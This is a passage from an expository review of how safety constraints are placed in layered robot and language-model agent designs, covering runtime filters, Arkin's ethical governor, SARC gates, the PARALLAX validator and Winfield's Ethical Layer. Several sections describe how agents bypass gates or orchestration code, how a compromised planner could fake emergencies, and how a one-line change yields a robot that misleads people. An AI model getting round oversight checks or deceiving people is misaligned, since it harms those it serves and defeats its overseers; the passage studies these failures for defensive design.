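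The best-known example is Auto GCAS, a system that stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case over Arizona in May 2016, when a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. His instructor, in another aircraft, told him three times over the radio to recover. During the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had understood the danger but had no way to act on it in time.

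The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with Lockheed Martin. According to AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, it has saved 12 pilots since 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the number at 13. The system times its intervention by comparing the aircraft's GPS position with a stored terrain map, as AFRL explains elsewhere, so an error in the map could cause it to fail.

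Auto GCAS's designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system doesn't act during landings or while the aircraft is refuelling in the air, when a sudden climb could be disastrous. Pilots can interrupt it or turn it off. To find out how late it should act, researchers had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. As a result, a recovery counts as a nuisance only if it begins 1.5 seconds or more before the last possible moment.

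The designers worked hard to avoid false alarms because pilots might respond by switching the system off. One pilot said that a single unnecessary climb would probably be enough to make them do so, and the system would then miss every real danger. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with lift doors, which can reopen unnecessarily without much harm because people can take the stairs. A care robot is probably somewhere in between. If it keeps stopping unnecessarily, staff will look for a way to turn off its speed limit.

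### Limits that change with the situation

Auto GCAS adjusts to context through modes that its designers wrote or that the pilot selects, including one with smaller margins for low flying. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) go further for mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Engineers do part of the analysis at design time, and the robot constructs the safe region for its current context while running. The design kept the system safe when the researchers injected faults, and it protected against errors by a controller trained by imitation. But the task was to follow a path, and doing that safely is still a matter of physical measurement.

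A controller could also learn its limits. Nesti and colleagues mention neural networks that estimate the region from which a backup can recover, but advise engineers to certify such a network before relying on it. Wabersich and colleagues use a learned approximation to speed up their filter, but state that the formal guarantees apply only to the exact version. So learning can make a limit more flexible or quicker to compute, but it tends to weaken the guarantees, one of the main reasons to put the limit in this layer. Researchers also use similar filters, called shields, to block dangerous actions while an agent is learning its task.

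Some limits need information that the controller doesn't have. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that most run-time filters check local matters such as collisions and road boundaries. Its own filter checks whether, after a command, the vehicle could still reach its checkpoints within its remaining budget and without entering restricted regions. That check requires the vehicle's route and goals, which in Gat's scheme belong to the layers above. The controller can quickly enforce whichever limit those layers select, but it will enforce a wrong one just as quickly.

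### The care robot's controller

The speed limit near people suits this layer best, though the 0.5-metre barrier isn't quite the rule the managers wanted. The barrier limits how fast the robot approaches a person, so the robot could still rush past a resident at arm's length as long as the distance between them wasn't shrinking. A cap on total speed, like the one in the rover's zones, would prevent that. But the rover's lidar could not tell a person from a wall, so a care robot with only that sensor would have to slow down near everything. The robot could instead use a camera and a neural network to recognise people, but the proof would then depend on the network.

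A barrier can also leave the robot stuck. If a resident stands in a doorway, the permitted command closest to "forward" is "stop", and the robot may wait indefinitely. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies unwanted resting points like this one, as well as filters that make a robot loop endlessly. The robot needs its upper layers to find another way through.

For the rest-hours rule, the controller could treat the doorway of each room as a fence, much as Guardrails did in the air. It would need another layer to switch the fence on and off and to recognise emergencies. If rest hours begin while the robot is 2 metres inside a room, h jumps to −2, and with α at 1 per second the condition requires the robot to leave at 2 m/s or more. That would break the speed limit if the resident were nearby, so the engineers would have to write a special case for a robot that is already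 inside.

The controller can do almost nothing about deception. No instrument measures whether a sentence about a pill is true, so engineers have no h to compute. They could block certain words, but a lie like "This is just your dessert" contains no suspicious ones. A language model that has learned to refuse may react almost as quickly and can respond to what a sentence means, but its refusals come without this kind of proof.

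### Bad readings and bad assumptions

Research on human error suggested that a constraint in the controller would fail through slip-like faults, such as a bad reading or a worn motor. The Segway's failure fits this well, because its filter applied the correct rule to a false position. The F-16's overshoot and the rover's small side zones fit less well. In both cases the system worked as designed, but the designers' assumptions about the machine were too simple. These failures are closer to rule-based mistakes, which were predicted for the sequencer.

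These examples can't show which kind of failure is more common. Cosner and colleagues deliberately added the error to their simulation and chose a camera whose errors they wanted to study. Most of the other tests took place in conditions the designers had prepared for.

The prediction that false alarms would be much easier to notice than misses holds up better. Pilots notice an unnecessary climb immediately, but the Segway's position estimate gave no sign that it had crossed the line. The suggested way to catch such a miss was a different kind of sensor, which the Segway already had in its wheels. The wheel sensors measured how far it had rolled, and over short trials they agreed closely with the motion-capture system. If the filter had compared their readings with the camera's, it could have detected the error before the vehicle reached the line.

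## What can a constraint written as a rule do, and how does it fail?

A rule can combine facts that a fast controller never has together, such as the time of day, whose room the robot is about to enter and whether anyone inside has called for help. People can also read a rule before the robot acts on it. In a layered agent, rules usually sit in the sequencer or in a gate between the planner and the motors or tools. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, described several such placements for armed military robots, with rules based on the laws of war.

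### Four places for the laws of war

Arkin's design has four ethical components, which Briggs (2010), in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, summarises from Arkin's 2009 book:

- Ethical behavioural control builds constraints into each of the robot's behaviours, so that none of them proposes a forbidden attack.
- The ethical governor checks each proposed attack just before it reaches the weapons.
- The ethical adaptor tightens the limits after the robot has done harm.
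- The responsibility advisor shows the human operator the rules and asks the operator to accept responsibility for the mission.

The governor is named after the device that James Watt fitted to steam engines to stop them running too fast. Briggs compares the first component to not shovelling in too much coal. This component cannot guarantee a permitted action, because the robot blends the outputs of several behaviours into one action, and a blend of permitted outputs is not necessarily permitted. Arkin called his ideas for it "initial thoughts" that needed more research. He and his colleagues built prototypes of only the other three components, so the design's comparison of placements is theoretical, not experimental.

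### How the governor works

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, place the governor between the robot's existing control system and its actuators. Each time the control system proposes to use a weapon, the governor goes through these steps:

1. It turns sensor readings, mission data and the proposed action into statements, such as "the target is near a medical facility". It works these out afresh in every cycle.
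2. It checks that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
3. It compares the statements with every active prohibition. If even one applies, it blocks the attack.
4. It looks for an obligation, which is a rule in the mission's orders that requires an attack in this situation. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.
5. It searches through weapons, aiming patterns and release positions for the combination that is most likely to succeed with the least harm to civilians. If the harm is still too great for the importance of the target, it blocks the attack.

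When the governor blocks an attack, it reports the reason to the planner and the operator, who can then change the plan. The first four steps suit Gat's sequencer because they apply stored rules without predicting results. The fifth step predicts the results of different attacks, so it suits a deliberator.

The researchers tested the governor in a simulator. In one scenario, loosely based on a real event, a drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral inside an area where it may attack. Its control system proposes to attack any enemy it has identified. The governor detects that the soldiers are near a cemetery, which counts as protected cultural property, and blocks the attack. In another scenario, an enemy convoy is near a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor chooses a weapon release position that spares both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The rules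 allow a low level of harm to civilians for a target this important.

These runs show that the logic works when its inputs are right. The cemetery and the hospital were known landmarks in the simulated area, and the weapons had hypothetical properties, so the scenarios can't show how often a real governor would be wrong.

### Facts the robot cannot perceive

The main criticism of the governor is that its rules depend on facts a robot may be unable to establish. Arkin and colleagues admit that their design assumes the robot can tell who is a legitimate target, an ability they describe as "beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They expect better sensors and shared data to solve the problem eventually. In an interview for the Fondazione Bassetti, Arkin said that the law is clear and that the hard part is understanding the situation through the fog of war.

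The certainty threshold in the second step stops the robot from firing when it is unsure, though it may move to get a better view. The threshold doesn't help when the robot is confident and wrong. Missing information about the target also prevents an attack, but missing information about the surroundings permits one because, as the procedure is written, a prohibition applies only if the matching statement is present. For example, if the map lacks a cemetery, the governor never produces the statement "near a cultural landmark", and the rule that protected the funeral has no effect.

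Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, at the US Naval Postgraduate School, object that earlier approaches to robot ethics either stayed highly abstract or tied their constraints so closely to one robot's architecture that nobody could reuse them. The second objection applies only partly to the governor, because it is separate from the system it checks. But its rules still depend on statements that a particular robot can produce.

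### Limits that tighten after harm

The adaptor keeps a running total that Arkin and colleagues call "guilt", though they stress that it is only a number and the robot feels nothing. After an attack, the robot estimates the harm it has done, with help from people on the ground. The total rises if the harm exceeds the governor's forecast by more than a set amount, or if an operator criticises the robot. As the total passes successive thresholds, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum, the robot can only do work such as reconnaissance. The total cannot fall during a mission unless an operator overrides it.

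In the simulated test, a robot helicopter predicted no harm to civilians, but the bomb it dropped killed two and badly damaged a building. The two deaths added 2 points, the underestimate of deaths added 50 and the underestimate of damage added 25. The adaptor multiplies the total of 77 by 0.75, a factor that is lower for more important missions. The result is about 58 out of a maximum of 100, leaving aside the formula's two other terms.

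The researchers chose these weights arbitrarily to show that the mechanism worked, but with these weights the total mostly measures how wrong the forecast was and barely reflects the deaths.

Arkin and colleagues think the method could also suit healthcare. For instance, a care robot might lose permission to enter bedrooms after two complaints. But the total rises only if somebody notices and reports the harm, and a resident with dementia may do neither.

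### Who accepts the rules

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe the fourth component, the responsibility advisor. Before a mission, the operator reads an explanation of each rule that obliges the robot to use force and ticks a box to accept it. Operators learn the standing prohibitions in training. Only a human may set a prohibition aside, after a warning about the consequences. Any changes the adaptor makes to the rules take effect only between missions, when the operator can inspect them.

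Arkin and colleagues also assign responsibility to the people who write the rules and those who translate them into a form the robot can use. They note that badly worded or explained rules of engagement have already contributed to soldiers' deaths and to breaches of the laws of war.

However, an operator ticking a box to accept the rules is weak protection against a rule-based mistake. A good rule looks sensible when read at a desk, and it may go wrong only in a situation that neither its author nor its reader has imagined. An operator who accepts the same rules before every mission may also stop reading them.

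### Gates around a software agent

SARC, Besanson's framework for language-model agents, applies rules at four points:

- A gate checks each action before the agent takes it.
- A monitor watches the action in progress and can interrupt it, for example when a tool has spent too much money.
- An auditor compares the situation before and after the action. It can't prevent that action, but it can prevent the next one.
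- A router sends doubtful cases to a person.

Each rule must state its source, its class (hard, soft or escalation), the condition that triggers it, the point where the agent's program checks it and the response. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires people to be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. For a purchasing agent, Besanson turns this into a rule that any order of €50,000 or more must wait for a manager's decision. If the manager doesn't answer within ten minutes, the system refuses the order. If the manager changes the order, the system checks the new version. The law doesn't specify the amount or the time limit, so the company has to choose both. An auditor can confirm that the agent followed the rule without learning whether the company chose well.

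Besanson ranks the places where a rule can sit from weakest to strongest. A rule in the prompt is weakest because it works only if the model complies. A rule in the orchestration code is stronger, but the agent may find a route that bypasses it. A rule enforced by the tool itself is stronger still, because the agent can't get round it, and a policy layer outside the agent's process is the strongest. This ranking matches the views of most of the agent builders Lyu and colleagues surveyed.

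Besanson advises putting each constraint in the lowest layer compatible with its class. The prompt is the lowest layer in this ranking, so he seems to mean that a rule should move only as far from the model as its importance requires. A preference about tone can stay in the prompt, while a hard constraint needs at least orchestration code. That minimum looks too low, because Besanson says an agent can bypass orchestration code. He separately requires that every route pass through the checks, but a designer who isn't sure they have found every route would do better to put a hard constraint in the tool or outside the agent.

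Besanson also advises against using a second language model to decide whether an action is acceptable. It would take as long as the model it checks and could be just as inconsistent. But Vaid's AI reviewer succeeded at rejecting cheats, which suggests that this advice is too strict for judgements that no simple rule can express. A model is still too slow for many checks.

### A test with simulated orders

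Besanson compared SARC with four simpler methods on a simulated purchasing task. An agent placed 1,000 orders at random, and its reward was the total it spent. It was supposed to get approval for orders over €50,000, slow down when its spending over 24 hours reached €475,000, and have a person review first-time suppliers. The table gives averages over 50 runs, each with a different random seed.

| Method | Large orders without approval | Breaches of the 24-hour limit | New suppliers without review | Cases sent to a person |
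|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit afterwards | 26.8 | 949.8 | 132.3 | 0 |
| Filter on the model's text | 19.4 | 947.4 | 132.7 | 0 |
| Rules in orchestration code | 0 | 935.6 | 129.0 | 0 |
| General policy engine | 0 | 937.1 | 0 | 133.8 |
| SARC | 0 | 98.8 | 0 | 160.2 |

SARC and two of the simpler methods let no large order through without approval. SARC did better on the 24-hour limit because it was the only method with an instruction to slow the agent down afterwards. Besanson says a policy engine with the same instruction would probably do about as well. The table therefore supports checking rules before an action instead of after it, and specifying a response for every rule, but it doesn't show that SARC enforces a given rule better than other software. One drawback is that SARC sent about one order in six to a person.

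Besanson then made the checks unreliable. When the hard rule missed 10% of violations and enforcement failed 5% of the time, 3.66 large orders got through per run. Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same answer, since 26.8 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.95) is about 3.9. The remaining violations depend both on errors in enforcement and on how many opportunities the agent has, although Besanson concludes that they depend only on the errors. With the same error rates, an agent that proposed twice as many large orders would get about twice as many through.

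The simulation also leaves out the ways agents get round rules. Because the orders were random, the agent never split a €60,000 order into two of €30,000. Nobody tried to trick it with malicious instructions either, as Besanson acknowledges.

### A planner that cannot act

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) deals with those omissions by treating the planner, a language model, as an enemy that may already be following an attacker's instructions. Rules in its prompt give no protection, because the model processes the rules and the attack in the same way. The reasoning program must therefore have no means of acting, and all reasoning must be kept out of the program that acts. A separate validator that the model can't read or change stands between them. Fokou compares this with operating systems, where a compromised program still can't reach the protected core directly.

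This makes it easier to meet SARC's requirement that no route bypass the checks. The designer doesn't have to find and guard every route from the model to the tools, because the model has no direct route.

The validator applies fixed rules to most actions and uses a language model only for cases that need judgement. The system also labels sensitive data and tracks it across tool calls, so the validator can flag an innocent-looking message that contains a password the agent read from a file earlier. Before a destructive action, the system saves a copy of whatever the action would destroy. This works for files but not for physical actions that can't be undone, such as a robot giving a resident a tablet to swallow.

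Fokou tested the validator by bypassing the model and sending it 280 harmful actions directly, so the result doesn't depend on how well-behaved the model is. The validator blocked 98.9% of them, letting about three through, and blocked all of them on its strictest setting. But a fixed list of attacks can't show how well the validator would work against an agent that learns from each refusal and tries again. The default setting also produced no false alarms, but even a test with 280 harmless actions could produce none if the true rate were about 1%.

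### One miss and a hundred false alarms

Even with a false alarm rate of 1%, most of the actions a gate blocks can be permitted ones. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 50 are forbidden, and its gate misses 2% of the forbidden actions and wrongly blocks 1% of the permitted ones. The gate would block 49 forbidden actions and about 100 permitted ones.

| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
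| 50 forbidden actions | 49 | 1 |
| 9,950 permitted actions | about 100 | about 9,850 |

One forbidden action gets through. The gate blocks about 149 actions, and about two-thirds of those blocks are wrong. It checks 199 permitted actions for every forbidden one, so even its small error rate on permitted actions produces more wrong blocks than correct ones.

Stricter settings make a larger share of the blocks wrong. If the designers halve the miss rate to 1% and the false alarm rate doubles to 2%, the gate lets through one forbidden action in every 20,000 actions instead of one in every 10,000, but four out of five blocks are wrong.

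Besanson recommends accepting false alarms for hard constraints, because the system can pass a blocked action to a person. In the original example, that person would review 149 actions and should approve all but 49. A tired reviewer could easily start approving nearly everything. If the reviewer wrongly approved 5% of the forbidden actions, two or three more would get through, which is more than the gate missed.

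The example also assumes that misses occur at random, but a missing rule lets through the same kind of action every time. An agent that keeps trying will eventually find the gap, and the gap will be hard to detect from average error rates.

### Missing, conflicting and misapplied rules

The damage from a missing rule depends on what the agent does when no rule applies. Arkin's governor requires an obligation before the robot can attack, so the robot holds its fire if the rule writers forget a type of target, but it may attack something it should have spared if they forget a prohibition. Similarly, if an office agent has a list of permitted recipients, an omission blocks a legitimate message and the sender will complain, whereas an omission from a list of forbidden recipients lets through a message that should have been blocked, and possibly nobody will notice.

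Rules can also conflict. Suppose a care robot must not enter bedrooms during rest hours but must check on anyone who has fallen, and a resident falls in her bedroom during rest hours. The governor would settle this by checking prohibitions before obligations. SARC applies a similar principle to several agents working together. If any agent's hard constraint forbids an action, the action is blocked, and if no permitted action remains, the case goes to a person. Cases that come from regulations get priority for that person's attention, followed by those from contracts and then operational ones.

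Both methods favour inaction, which is sensible for weapons and purchase orders but could leave the resident on the floor. Arkin and colleagues suggest that healthcare would need deontic logic, a formal logic of obligation and permission, whereas the laws of war are fairly clear about what they forbid and require. This logic can help designers find conflicts between rules, but people still have to decide which rule takes priority. The number of rule pairs to check for conflicts also grows quickly, from 3 in a home with 3 rules to 190 in a home with 20.

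A good rule applied in the wrong situation is harder to find, because the agent's log still matches the rule. Besanson's program for comparing an agent's log with its rules found no discrepancies in any of the SARC runs, and it would have found none even if the approval threshold had been ten times too high. Similarly, he argues that if a court changes how it reads a regulation and nobody updates the rule, the log will still match the rule while the agent breaks the law.

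### Exceptions and rules about rules

Designers usually repair a rule by adding exceptions. For example, the care robot may not enter a bedroom during rest hours unless the resident presses the call button, a fall sensor goes off or a nurse gives permission. This resolves the conflict about the fallen resident, but only when the sensor works. Each exception depends on another fact that the robot may get wrong.

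An exception can also be used to get around the rule. If the robot's planner can declare an emergency, it can open any door. If an attacker may control the planner, as Fokou assumes, the gate should rely on evidence from the call button or the nurse and ignore the planner's reports.

For cases that no exception covers, *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2020) adds rules about rules, which check an agent's behaviour while it runs. Costantini argues that proofs done before an agent starts work are not enough if the agent later learns new rules or meets agents its designers didn't know about. One kind of check applies to quick reactions and depends on the context. Another covers longer stretches of time and can have four parts: events that start the check, a property that should then hold, later events that make the check irrelevant, and a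 repair.

In the care home, such a check might start when the robot enters a bedroom for an emergency during rest hours. The robot should leave within ten minutes, unless a nurse asks it to stay. If it stays longer without being asked, it calls the nurse and loses its emergency access. This check works the same whether or not the emergency was real, so it limits the damage when the fall sensor is wrong.

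Costantini also describes a "disobeying robot" that can refuse to carry out built-in behaviour that would break a rule it has learned for the present context. Arkin and colleagues, however, don't trust a robot to set aside its own rules. The two positions are compatible if the robot may add restrictions but only a person, or an exception that a person wrote in advance, may remove them. Added restrictions can still do harm, since a robot that learns an extra reason to stay out of bedrooms could fail to help the fallen resident.

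Somebody still has to decide what the extra rules should monitor. Costantini cites the view that specifying what to monitor is the biggest bottleneck in putting run-time checks to use. Rules about rules can catch errors in situations nobody foresaw, but only the kinds of error their designers anticipated.

### The care robot's rules

A rule can set the care robot's speed limit, such as 0.3 m/s in the dining room at mealtimes, but a gate that checks each action before it starts can't enforce that limit. The gate might approve a drive to the kitchen at 0.8 m/s a moment before a resident steps out of a doorway. SARC's monitor could watch the drive in progress, but to react in time it would have to do the same work as the controller's filter.

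The rest-hours constraint suits this layer much better. It depends on a clock, a list of rooms and a few reports of emergencies, and the managers can read it and change it. It would be strongest outside the robot, in an electronic lock that won't open for the robot during rest hours. But a lock that checks only the time would also keep the robot out during an emergency, so the managers would have to connect it to the call buttons and fall sensors.

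For doubtful cases, the robot could ask the night nurse. SARC's rule of treating no answer as a refusal is dangerous here. It works for a purchase order, because the company can place the order the next morning, but a resident who has fallen may not be able to wait. The managers need to consider how soon inaction does harm when they set the deadline for an answer and decide what the robot does if none comes, perhaps calling a second nurse or an ambulance.

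They also need to limit how often the robots ask. In the standard queueing model that Besanson uses, if one nurse spends an average of six minutes on each call and the home's robots make five calls an hour at random times, a call waits six minutes on average. At nine calls an hour, it waits 54 minutes.

Rules can prevent some kinds of deception about medication. The managers could limit the robot to approved sentences about medicines, with the drug's name filled in from the resident's record. They could also require it to tell residents when the kitchen has marked a dish as containing medicine. The robot would then no longer deliver the crushed tablet in silence, as long as someone had marked the dessert. But if a resident asked whether this was the tablet that made her ill last week, the robot would have no approved answer and would have to fetch a nurse. The robot can follow these rules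 and still mislead a resident in any way they don't cover, because they apply to sentences and records rather than to whether she is being misled.

### Predicted and unpredicted failures

The comparison with human error led to two predictions about rules in the sequencer. They would fail through rule-based mistakes, and these mistakes would be hard to notice because the log would show the robot following its rules. SARC's log checker closely fits the second prediction, since it can detect when a rule is broken but not when the rule itself is bad. The tests provide little evidence for rule-based mistakes, because Arkin's and Besanson's simulations used rules written for the situations they simulated, which gave those rules little chance to be wrong. The best example of such a mistake is still the original MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX.

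The other predicted failure for this layer was a lapse, such as an out-of-date record. Examples would be the cemetery missing from the map, the dessert that nobody marked, and a rule that nobody updated after a court decision. Such lapses are plausible, but none of these simulations measured how common they are.

Arkin worried most about errors in perception, which the predictions counted as a problem for the controller but not for rules. A rule about combatants or emergencies depends on a system that can recognize them, which is often harder than measuring a distance. A false reading in the controller is still a number that can be checked against another sensor. But once the governor has turned that reading into the statement "the target is a combatant", the governor applies its rules as if the statement were true.

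## What can a constraint applied by planning and prediction do, and how does it fail?

A robot that predicts what will happen next might prevent harm that nobody listed in advance. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) imagines a robot near a person about to walk into a hole. The robot will stand still or turn away if it considers only its own safety, but if it also predicts the person's path, it can find a third option, which is to block the person's way.

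The roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues built a robot like this in 2014. It carried a simulator, called a consequence engine, with models of the surroundings, other robots and its own controller. Every half second, the engine could simulate about 30 next actions and score each outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (very dangerous); a collision scored 4. If all the actions left the person equally safe, the robot could do whatever was safe for itself. Otherwise, it was meant to choose the action least dangerous to the person, even if that meant a collision.

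In the tests, small wheeled robots stood in for people. When one "person" was heading for danger, the robot rescued it every time. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) reports that when two were in danger, the robot rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%, so it saved neither in roughly 42%. *On internal models, part 2* (Winfield, 2014) shows a run in which the robot dithered and saved neither.

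### The Ethical Layer

Winfield and Dieter Vanderelst then developed the engine into a fourth layer that engineers could add to a three-layer robot. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, describe four parts:

1. The generation module lists possible actions, including some that the robot's controller did not propose.
2. The prediction module simulates the outcome of each.
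3. The evaluation module scores the outcomes against ethical rules. It can block an action, force the robot to carry one out, or ask for more alternatives.
4. The interpretation module explains the choice to people.

This layer applies its rules to predicted outcomes, whereas Arkin's governor compares most proposed attacks with stored prohibitions. The layer can evaluate a goal ("deliver the package to room 221"), a task ("open the door") or a single movement ("turn the wrist"). To evaluate a goal, it uses its copy of the robot's controller to break the goal into tasks and the tasks into movements, then simulates the movements. The simulation might show the robot bumping into someone behind the door during the delivery. The generation module could then propose that the robot warn that person first.

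Instead of simulating an action, the layer could predict its outcome by looking up stored pairs of actions and outcomes. This takes less computing but may fail in a situation the robot has never met. The difference between the two methods resembles Cushman's distinction between habits and forecasts in people.

### Four experiments and a surprise

Vanderelst and Winfield tested the Ethical Layer with two small humanoid NAO robots. One had the layer and the other played a person. The robots walked in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena with two destinations, at least one of them "dangerous". The researchers took their rules from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put protecting people first, obeying them second and self-preservation third. They did not claim that these laws suit real robots.

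The layer scored the safety of each robot's predicted final position as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the distance from the danger in metres. Ending up at the danger scores about 0.08, and ending up half a metre away scores 0.92. A "person" with a score of 0.75 or less, which means within about 36 centimetres, counted as in danger. The layer then ignored the robot's own score. It also ignored that score whenever the robot was under orders. It intervened only if its best and worst options differed by more than 0.2.

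| Experiment | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | The robot sets off for the dangerous place; the "person" stands still | The layer sends the robot to the safe place |
| Obedience | The same, but the "person" has ordered the robot to go there | The robot goes to the dangerous place |
| Human safety | The "person" walks towards the danger; the robot is going elsewhere | The robot blocks the "person", then continues |
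| Human safety and obedience | The same, but the "person" has ordered the robot to go elsewhere | The robot blocks the "person" first, then obeys |

The same program produced all four results. The second is weaker than it looks, because the layer did nothing to make the robot obey. Every option left the "person" equally safe, so the layer did not distinguish between them and let the robot carry on. If the controller had ignored the order, the layer would not have detected this. *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) corrected this by adding a score of 1 for following an order and −1 for disregarding it.

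Vanderelst and Winfield also sent two robots, standing in for people, towards two different dangers. They thought the rescuing robot should stop the one closest to danger first and then try to stop the other. Instead it went to the slower one, which was further from danger. The layer added up the two safety scores and picked the single action with the best total, so it never considered two rescues in a row. Saving the slower person is defensible if the robot can reach only one, but it didn't check whether it could reach both. They had not foreseen this behaviour, even though they had written the rules and there were only three robots in the arena.

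The result also shows how a score differs from a constraint. The layer put people's safety above everything else, but it would trade one person's safety against another's. Asimov's first law also forbids harm through inaction, so a robot cannot always satisfy it by doing nothing.

### One module or many

Vanderelst and Winfield accept that designers could spread ethics through the whole controller, and they think human brains probably work that way. They give five engineering reasons for putting ethics in a separate layer: designers can reuse it on different robots, it can check behaviour just before the robot acts, people can verify it independently, users can swap in different ethics for different jobs, and it holds all the data needed to explain a decision.

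The case for independent verification is the strongest, since other researchers later carried out such a verification. The case for reuse is only partly convincing. The overall structure can be reused on another robot, but each robot needs a new model of its controller and of the people around it. The layer holds the data needed for an explanation, but the experiments did not include the interpretation module.

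A last-moment check is useful only if every action goes through it. Robohub, a robotics website, describes the earlier consequence engine as a governor that rules out actions, but the Ethical Layer can also give the robot a new destination. The layer needs this power to rescue anyone, but it also means that a fault in the layer can start a harmful action as well as fail to stop one.

The ease of swapping one set of ethics for another is a risk as well as a benefit. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, demonstrated this with a game in which a "person" had to choose between two buttons. Only the robot knew which was correct. It could do nothing, walk to either button or point to either one, and it predicted that the "person" would go wherever it pointed. The researchers then changed one line of code, the one that determined whose outcome counted:

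| Type of robot | Score that it maximises | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The person's outcome | Points to the correct button if the "person" heads for the wrong one |
| Competitive | Its own outcome | Goes to the correct button itself |
| Aggressive | Minus the person's outcome | Points to the wrong button if the "person" heads for the correct one |

The aggressive robot gained nothing by this. It left the "person" alone when they were already making a mistake.

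This is a good reason to protect such a module from tampering, but a weaker reason to spread ethics through the controller. Somebody who can rewrite one module can probably rewrite others, and a change would be harder to find in a controller with no clear ethical part. A dishonest robot could also use predictions of how people respond to advice just as well if they were stored elsewhere. The single module is dangerous because it combines prediction with the power to impose actions. If someone reversed the scores in a gate that could only block actions, the gate might stop a rescue, but it could not produce the misleading gesture.

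Vanderelst and Winfield considered making each robot confirm its rules with a secure server, but doubted that this would deter a determined designer or hacker. They called for regulation instead. Winfield later wrote that the risk of tampering raised serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars.

### What the proofs cover

Dennis and colleagues used model checking to try to prove that a consequence engine follows its priorities. A model checker works through every possible run of a system and looks for one that breaks a stated property. They rewrote the engine in a form that the checker could handle and gave it four unnamed actions. Each action could have any combination of four bad outcomes, such as the person falling into the hole or the robot colliding with something, which makes 65,536 cases across the four actions. In every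 case, the engine chose an action that it predicted would end with the person in the hole only if it predicted the same for every other action.

Dennis and colleagues also tested the engine in a simulated world, a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. They could not prove that nobody would fall in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. The simulated robot always saved the first person but lost the second about 72% of the time, whereas the physical robots described above often lost both. They attribute the difference mainly to the cruder simulated world, where the robot could reach any square in one step.

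Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, brought the proof closer to a working robot. They replaced the single score with a list of comparisons in order of priority, which is easier for people to read and for a checker to handle, and added a log of every prediction and decision. Their layer sits between the tasks and the movements, and it generates its own plans only when every proposal from the controller leaves the person in danger.

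The checker confirmed that the module respected the order of Asimov's laws when it compared two plans, and checking each property took less than a minute. With three plans, the number of combinations grew so much that the researchers stopped the check after a week. They then assumed that if plan 1 is safer than plan 2, and plan 2 is safer than plan 3, plan 1 is safer than plan 3. With this and similar assumptions, checking each property took about three days. Bremner and colleagues consider three plans enough because the layer generates three of its own, but in their rescue experiments the robot compared five.

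The proof applies to a model that software extracted from the robot's program, and it covers only the decision module. It takes the predictions as given. In one experiment the predicted walking times were wrong, so the robot met the "person" from the side instead of on their path. It still prevented the harm because it kept replanning, but the proof did not cover this. Bremner and colleagues write that a check like this can show that the robot's "actions are taken for the right reasons".

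The reasons themselves can also be bad. Vanderelst and Winfield hope that verification will detect surprises like the one with two people. Verification could detect that surprise only if somebody had first specified that the robot should help the person closest to danger, and the researchers hadn't realised they needed to specify this.

### Values at the top, or reasons at the side

*Conceptual Framework for Autonomous Cognitive Entities* (Shapiro, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes ACE, a six-layer framework for agents built on language models. The highest layer, the Aspirational Layer, holds the agent's values, and the lowest carries out tasks. The layers between them handle strategy, the agent's model of itself, task management and decision control. Information travels in both directions, so the top layer can monitor and correct the others.

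Placing values in the top layer lets them influence the choice of goals, which a gate near the motors can't do. But a top layer that monitors and corrects doesn't necessarily check each action before it happens, so if an office agent sends a client's files to the wrong person, the correction may come too late. The top layer also depends on what the lower ones report. ACE is a conceptual framework from a time when agents built on language models were still new.

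GRACE, a more recent design, is closer to a gate. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, argue that most agents mix moral requirements with the pursuit of goals, which makes both hard to inspect. They separate the two:

- The Moral Module uses explicit logic to work out which kinds of action are permissible.
- The Decision-Making Module, which can be a language model, chooses a particular action of one of those kinds.
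- The Guard checks the action before the agent carries it out.
- A Moral Advisor, such as a person or a committee, corrects the system and gives a reason.

Their example is an imaginary therapy assistant that starts with two reasons for action, to protect private data and to follow the patient's wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The location is private, so the Moral Module requires the assistant to protect it, and the assistant does nothing. The advisor objects that it should have reported the risk. The system adds reporting the risk as a new reason and ranks it above privacy.

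In the next example, a patient sends the same message but asks the assistant not to intervene. Reporting the risk conflicts with the patient's wish, and the system doesn't rank one above the other. It therefore treats both reporting and not intervening as permissible and leaves the choice to the Decision-Making Module. That module decides to call for help, and the Guard can check that the number belongs to an emergency service.

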